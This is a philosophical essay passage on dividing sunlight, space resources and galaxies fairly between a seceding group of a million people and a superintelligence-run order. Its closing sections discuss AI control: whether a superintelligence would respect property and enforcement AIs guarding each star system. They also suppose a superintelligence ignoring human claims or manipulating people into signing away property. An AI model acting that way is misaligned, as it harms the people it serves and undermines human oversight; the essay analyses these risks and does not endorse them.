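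The Sioux case shows the difference between what people accept and what others owe them. The treaty of 1868 required the signatures of three quarters of the adult men for any sale of reservation land. In 1876 Congress refused to pay for any more food for the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills. The Sioux had lost their weapons and horses and depended on those rations to survive. A tenth of the men signed, far fewer than the treaty required.

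## Equal shares of sunlight and space

Rules for dividing manufactured wealth depend on who made it, but nobody made sunlight, asteroids or stars. The main theories of territory don't help much either, because nobody has ancestral ties to a distant star or has governed one, and Simmons lets people own only what they use. If neither the million nor anyone in the remaining order has a special claim to these resources, the simplest view is that everybody has an equal claim.

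Left-libertarians, who defend the compromise between self-ownership and equality that Cohen examined, have developed this view in the most detail. The difficulty is defining an equal share when no two places are alike.

### Sharing the value

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner divides the value of natural resources instead of the resources themselves. Each site's owner owes a global fund the site's unimproved value, what it would be worth without anyone's buildings, drains or roads. The fund then pays everyone the same amount. An acre in the middle of Tokyo therefore costs its owner far more than an acre of the Sahara.

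Suppose all the land and ore on Earth, unimproved, would rent for 50 units a year. The million people's equal share of the rent is 0.005 units. Their district is about twice their equal share of the land, so if it is of average quality, they owe 0.01 units and get 0.005 back. They could keep all 30,000 km² for a net payment of 0.005 units a year, a quarter of what they use. On the egalitarian reading of Simmons, they would have to give up half the district instead.

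If the fund also covers space, and the order uses orbits and asteroids with an unimproved rent of 100 units, the fund collects 150 and the million people's share rises to 0.015. They still owe 0.01, so they receive a net 0.005 units a year instead of paying that amount. A group that plans to live quietly on Earth therefore has a strong interest in including space, because the order would account for nearly all use of it.

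Peter Vallentyne, another left-libertarian, measures value by competitive prices, the prices at which demand for each resource would equal its supply. The price of a resource reflects what everyone else gives up when someone holds it. A river that no outsider wants therefore has a price of zero, even if the people beside it love it.

But a superintelligence might want the river a great deal. The family with the vegetable field would also owe the fund the field's new rent of $500,000 a year. If rents had risen a thousandfold everywhere, the family's income from the fund would have risen just as much, and they could afford to stay. If only their field's rent had risen, because it lay beside the one good river, they would probably have to leave. Stilz's occupancy rights would protect them from this, so equal shares of value need some exemption for people's homes. The fund would lose little rent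 by exempting homes in space, where hardly anyone lives yet.

### Places without a common price

Any price for the million's burial hill depends on what someone thinks the hill is for. A mining engineer would value it for its copper, while the million value it because their ancestors are buried there. Avery Kolers argues in *Land, Conflict, and Justice* (2009) that peoples differ so deeply in how they understand land that no neutral measure can compare what they hold. Under competitive prices, the million would pay for copper they never intend to mine, and they would pay more whenever other people's demand for copper rose.

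Vallentyne could fairly answer that leaving the copper in the ground keeps it from others, whatever the reason. That answer is weaker if the order's wealth sets the price. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) suggests a remedy. He imagines shipwrecked people who auction an island's resources among themselves, each with the same number of clamshells to bid. Nobody ends up preferring another person's bundle, because anyone could have bid for it. Such an auction would let the million spend heavily on their hill and do without something else.

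In *On Global Justice* (2012), Mathias Risse argues that humanity owns the Earth in common, because everyone needs its resources and nobody made them. Common ownership in his sense gives each person an equal opportunity to meet basic needs, not an equal share of the Earth, so it doesn't require pricing the whole world. In his view, a country that uses its land and resources much less than others do has a weaker case for keeping immigrants out. The million's district has half the average population density, so the order might ask them to admit another million people, though the request would be less reasonable if most of the district is bare rock.

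If Risse's view were extended to space, the million would get very little. People who can feed themselves from a district on Earth don't need an asteroid to survive, so the order could take almost everything beyond the atmosphere. Equal division seems fairer in space. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for people's different ties to places, but this matters less there because hardly anyone has ties to galaxies too faint to see.

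### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is closer to common ownership than to equal division. Article II, which Salter (2026) discusses in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, bars nations from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use them. By the same principles, the order couldn't gain title to Mars by covering it with factories, and the million couldn't gain title to a ten-thousandth of it by fencing it off.

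States disagree about who owns resources mined in space. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they extract there, and Luxembourg passed a similar one in 2017. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States launched in 2020, also treat extraction as compatible with Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Supporters compare extraction to fishing, because a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. Opponents can reply that lunar ice doesn't replenish itself as fish do, so a company that takes all the ice in a crater has taken what made the crater valuable. The Moon Agreement of 1979 bars anyone from owning resources still in the ground, but fewer than twenty states are parties to it.

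The dispute continues. According to the Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries have signed the Artemis Accords and 13 have joined the International Lunar Research Station, a rival project led by China and Russia, though only five countries have landed on the Moon. The United Nations committee on outer space met on 24 September 2026, the first of six planned meetings (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). Six weeks later, the White House declared the solar system open to use and permanent settlement by American citizens, and looked forward to settlement beyond it (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*).

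If anyone may keep what they extract, the resources go to whoever reaches them first, which would almost always be the superintelligence. A claim based on location wouldn't help the million either. In 1976 eight countries on the equator declared that they owned the parts of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over the same point on Earth. Other states rejected the claim, and the million would probably fare no better if they claimed the sky above their district.

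### A ten-thousandth of the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Divided equally among ten billion people, that is 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts each, or about 1,900 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts the whole world now uses. A group of a million would have 3.8 × 10²² watts. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the group could use its full share only by putting collectors in orbit around the Sun.

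Unequal shares could matter a good deal. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a country or company able to grab unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. Its energy supply might grow a billionfold.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) describes a possible system in which everyone owns an equal share of the Sun's output. Anyone whose solar panels collect more than their share has to rent the extra from others. A central database lists what each person charges, and the state matches each renter with the cheapest share still available. The million could leave their shares unused and live on the rent.

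However, the rent would be tiny for a long time. If the order's energy use had grown in step with its output, it would run on about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly half of one person's slice, and billions of people would be competing to supply it. If its energy use kept doubling every ten years, the order would still be using only 6% of the Sun's output after 300 years. It would reach 100% about forty years after that.

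*Splitting the Sun Equally* also argues that charging for sunlight too early would only discourage people from collecting it. But an owner can sell a permanent right to sunlight long before the sunlight is scarce, and the price of that right then depends mostly on how patient people are. Suppose a share will bring in $1 a year forever, starting in 340 years. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would sell it today for about a millionth of a dollar, while someone who discounts at 1% would pay about $3.40. A superintelligence that expects to last for billions of years might be more patient still, and could buy the rights to most of the Sun's light at prices the sellers considered good.

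The million should therefore be wary of accepting the present price of their sunlight as a final settlement. The order would give up almost nothing by granting them a permanent right when they leave, which could be worth a great deal to their descendants.

### Counting galaxies

How many galaxies people could reach depends on how fast they travel, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimate the number for three speeds in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) gives a higher figure, which counts all the galaxies that a signal or spacecraft leaving now could ever affect at speeds up to that of light.

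| Speed | Reachable galaxies | The million's share |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of light | 116 million | 11,600 |
| 80% | 762 million | 76,200 |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 413,000 |
| The speed of light | About 20 billion | 2 million |

Four billion reachable galaxies is a reasonable estimate if probes can travel at 99% of the speed of light. A group of a million would then get about 400,000 galaxies, or two fifths of a galaxy each. A treaty that promised a fixed number would be risky, since better engines could multiply the total by five. Promising one ten-thousandth of the galaxies that turn out to be reachable would be safer.

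Giving each group the same number of galaxies could leave them with very unequal shares, because a small galaxy may have a few million stars and a giant one more than a trillion. Counting stars would be fairer, but stars differ too. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, has about an eighth of the Sun's mass, but it is so dim that matching the Sun's output would take roughly 600 stars like it. Together they would contain more than 70 times as much matter as the Sun and shine for trillions of years, while the Sun has about five billion left. People who wanted a lot of energy soon would choose the Sun, while those who wanted to last as long as possible would choose the 600 dim stars.

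Distance matters at least as much. If someone drew the million people's galaxies by lot from across the reachable universe, the nearest would probably be about a hundred million light years away. The Andromeda galaxy is only two and a half million light years away, and the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars much closer than that. The million people's equal share of those stars would be ten million. Nearly everyone would trade several remote galaxies for a modest part of the Milky Way.

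Dworkin's auction could handle these differences, since people who cared about distance would bid for near stars and leave the far ones to others. But a superintelligence bidding for the order would know much better than the million which galaxies were worth having. Drawing lots separately within each band of distance would be cruder but harder to exploit. Everyone would get the same mixture of near and far, and could trade afterwards if the rules allowed it.

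### The allocation in AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published one of the few detailed plans for dividing space. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan for space is in an epilogue and a supplement. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the team kept it out of the main text because policymakers in Washington might find auctions for galaxies too strange.

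Under the plan, governments agree on a treaty with help from superintelligences, and people everywhere receive claims to space. In a world of ten billion people, an equal claim would be a ten-billionth of whatever people can reach. Owners may trade their claims for assets on Earth, perhaps after a waiting period. All owners must follow some common rules, including bans on slavery and torture. One option is to reserve a tenth of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. One reason not to divide resources by bargaining power is that people who expected this would spend the years before superintelligence competing for position instead of cooperating on safety.

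The plan begins fairly close to Steiner's equality but may not stay there, because people who already own a lot on Earth can buy other people's galaxies. The final division would then partly reproduce the distribution of wealth at the time advanced AI arrived. The plan's rationale for tolerating this drawback is that even the poorest would be very rich by the standards of 2026. Critics fear that the prospect of buying galaxies would make people scramble for wealth now, which is the kind of competition the plan is meant to avoid. A prize for altruists might not help much, because people who want a galaxy have a strong reason to appear altruistic.

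If the order had already handed out claims like these, each of the million would own part of a galaxy before leaving. People who move abroad normally keep the houses they own, so leaving the order probably shouldn't cancel a claim to a star. If the order had kept space in common, the million would have to ask for their share as part of the settlement.

### Whether people may sell their galaxies

The million have a good reason to sell some of their galaxies. They can't use most of their galaxies for millions of years, but they need power stations, spare chips and a chip plant within twenty years. Trading for these could make the new state much more secure.

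It is hard to say how much people would get for selling their claims. Everything people own today is worth very roughly $500 trillion. If all the reachable galaxies were worth the same amount, an equal claim for each of ten billion people would be worth $50,000. But buyers couldn't pay that to everyone at once without giving up everything they had, so either most people would keep their claims or the price would fall far below $50,000.

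Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of owners ended up controlling the most valuable companies. The million would know even less about what they were selling than the Russians did, since hardly anyone knows what a galaxy is good for, and their buyer would understand it far better than they would.

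They might also be selling years of life. A mind running on a computer needs energy for as long as it runs, so someone with a thousand galaxies might be able to live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. A second million years of life might be worth about as much as the first, whereas a second mansion adds little comfort. If so, unequal shares of space would be more serious than unequal luxuries, even if everyone were rich.

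One response is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody may sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them for thousands of years. Many countries already stop people from selling a kidney or signing away a state pension. Inalienable shares would guarantee that the million still had theirs when they left, even if their grandparents had wanted to give them up. But the rule would also prevent the million from trading galaxies for spare parts, which may be the most useful trade they could make. Leases of a century or so would be a sensible compromise, because they would raise some money now and leave the galaxies to later generations.

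Another response is to release space in stages. The AI 2040 plan considers distributing 10% of the resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. The stages could also be based on distance. A first zone reaching 1,000 light years from the Sun would contain roughly ten million stars, so the million people would get about a thousand of them and have to wait for the rest. If the first division went badly, people could improve the rules before the next one.

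The million would lose little by waiting. Ord estimates that the part of the universe people can affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Over a century, the million would therefore lose less than a hundredth of a galaxy out of 400,000, although even that is hundreds of millions of stars. Forethought suggests delaying decisions about space to keep humanity's options open, and would also make new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But the million would be foreigners by the second division, and the order could leave them out unless a treaty guaranteed their share in every later division.

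### Copies and descendants

Equal shares per person give people a reason to multiply. *Splitting the Sun Equally* considers a simulated brain with the legal rights of a person. The brain buys a lot of computing power, runs a million copies of itself, uses their shares of sunlight to manipulate the market, and then puts all but one of the copies into storage. Nobody could do this with children, who take years to raise and might not cooperate.

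The order could do the same on a larger scale. If it created ninety billion digital people just before the division, the world's population would rise to a hundred billion and the million's share would fall from 400,000 galaxies to 40,000. The million could try to create more digital people too, but the order has nearly all the computers.

A rule that a person and all their copies share one claim would remove the incentive to make copies. The rule looks fair when the copies are first made, but less fair after a thousand years, when they have different friends, memories and beliefs and have become different people by most standards. It would be simpler to base shares on the population at an agreed date. The million could ask for the day they announced their vote, so that neither side could increase its share by adding people after the announcement. Anyone who made more people after that date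 would have to provide for them.

Eric Rakowski defends a rule of this sort for ordinary families in *Equal Justice* (1991). He thinks parents who choose to have children should provide the children's shares themselves, rather than make everyone else's smaller. But children don't choose their parents, and someone with ninety-nine siblings would start life with a hundredth of what an only child got. Steiner takes the more radical view that people who don't exist yet have no rights against people living now, because a right is a form of control that only an existing person can exercise. The present generation could then divide everything among themselves, which is hard to accept when they would be dividing most of the universe.

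Population growth could outgrow any fixed share. If the million doubled their numbers every fifty years, they would have one person for each star in their 400,000 galaxies after about 1,760 years. Nothing they launched could have travelled more than 1,760 light years by then, so nearly all of them would live in a small part of the Milky Way. The million's descendants would care much more about the stars near the Sun than about the number of galaxies in the treaty, which is another reason to press for a good share of the nearest stars.

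### Who would uphold the shares

Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks it is a mistake to expect any of this property to exist, because ownership lasts only while someone with enough power upholds it, and a superintelligence would have more power than any owner or government. It might ignore a deed to a galaxy the way people ignore the marks dogs leave on trees. Lermen adds that even an AI that respected contracts could easily persuade people to sign their property away. Several AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, but that wouldn't give them a reason to respect anyone else's.

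Biology provides a partial reply. John Maynard Smith showed that animals in a contest can do well by fighting when they already hold the resource and retreating when they don't. This rule saves both animals from injury and needs no courts, so respect for possession isn't merely a human habit. But the rule works because both sides stand to lose from a fight, and a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by fighting the million.

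Lermen's objection is much stronger against people who hope to swap shares in an AI company for galaxies than against the million. A superintelligence that lets the million leave has already respected a claim it could have ignored, and might respect others for the same reason. Lermen also argues that an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. That argument favours equal shares over the shareholders' claims.

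The million would still have to get to their property. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines how the first country to build an industry in space might exclude the rest. Occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would raise a rival's costs by only about 5 to 7%. Shooting down rockets as they took off would work better. A system aimed at today's launch sites would cost roughly $150 billion to $390 billion, or up to $1.6 trillion over twenty years, by their estimate, and the United States could already afford it. A superintelligence could afford it much more easily, and might have to watch only one launch site if the group had one district.

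A share of space is therefore worth little without a right of passage. South Sudan had the same problem with its oil, which had to cross Sudan to be exported. The million could ask for guaranteed launches, or ask the order to collect their sunlight and beam the power to them. The second option would be cheaper but would let the order cut off their power.

### Governing what one owns

A group could own a star without having the right to make law there. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard. If the million travelled in ships that the order had registered, they would stay under the order's law all the way to their own asteroid. To avoid this, they would need to register their own ships, which would require having a recognised state first. Salter suggests that private settlements may be easier to reconcile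 with the treaty than public ones. A private owner can set many rules for a habitat's residents, as a landlord does, but some state has to supervise the owner.

Sharing resources equally doesn't settle who should govern them, since Armstrong's distinction between resources and jurisdiction applies to stars as much as to copper. The best argument for full self-government around an uninhabited star is that the million's descendants would be the only residents, so nobody else seems to have a reason to run their schools or courts. But outsiders do have an interest in what the settlers might do to them.

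Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI to enforce a short list of rules. The name comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and their property. AI 2040's supplement had briefly mentioned a similar idea as a way to stop colonies from seizing space that belongs to others.

The main reason is distance. If an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would have good reasons to leave the response to others. Punishment would come too late to deter anyone, so enforcement has to be on the spot and prevent the offence. Forethought allows that stars may be easy to defend, which would let most communities live safely without a common ruler. Even then, a single community could race outwards and burn up resources to claim more, create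 suffering on an enormous scale, or perhaps destroy the universe. One speculative way to destroy it is to create a bubble of altered physics that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter inside it.

These chances add up over many stars. The million's 400,000 galaxies might contain 4 × 10¹⁶ stars. If the million settled every star and each settlement had a one-in-a-trillion chance of attempting something catastrophic, about 40,000 settlements would attempt it. A ban that was 99.9% effective would still fail about 40 times. Forethought therefore wants enforcement that works every time, and hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could provide it.

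A nightwatchman could also make trade possible. Suppose someone on Earth agrees to run a program for a partner in the Andromeda galaxy, who promises to do the same in return. If the partner cheats, the honest side will work for nothing for more than two million years before finding out. An AI at each end could check that both were keeping the bargain, and might also collect taxes for shared projects such as defence or research.

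To do its job, the nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would watch large factories and new AI systems, audit how people used their computers, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Apart from these restrictions, the settlers could govern themselves as they liked. They would own the star's energy, but they wouldn't fully control their borders or have final authority over the use of force.

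That is an awkward offer to people who left because they didn't want a superintelligence over them, since they would find another one at every star they settled. The million would also have little say in its rules. Forethought suggests that a vote of everyone could add new prohibitions, and in a vote of ten billion the million would have 0.01% of the votes. They would do better to insist on a treaty that listed the prohibitions and required their consent to add more. That would protect them against a majority that wanted to regulate how they lived, but it would also make it slower to ban newly discovered dangers.

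Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could permanently stop moral progress, while one that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave gaps for dangerous people to use. If every nightwatchman had the same design, one fault could affect every settled star. Varying the designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Some people would also feel that constant surveillance made their lives worse or less free. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, since a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others, but then nothing would prevent cruelty inside each galaxy.

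The proposal depends on being able to prove that a nightwatchman will enforce its short list and do nothing else. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees of this. If only the order's superintelligence could understand the proof, the million would be relying on the word of the government they had left. They could reasonably ask for a simpler nightwatchman that their own engineers could inspect, and agree to send out no probes until they had one. At Ord's rate of loss, they would lose less than a tenth of a galaxy even if the inspection took a thousand years.

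The case for a resident AI is also much weaker in the solar system. Forethought wants reliable enforcement in every inhabited star system, presumably including this one. But the order is close enough to notice an attack or an illegal launch from the district within seconds, and it could respond from outside. Only an experiment that might destroy everything at once would need a guard on site. Inspecting the few laboratories able to attempt one would leave the rest of the district free of the superintelligence, as the million wanted.
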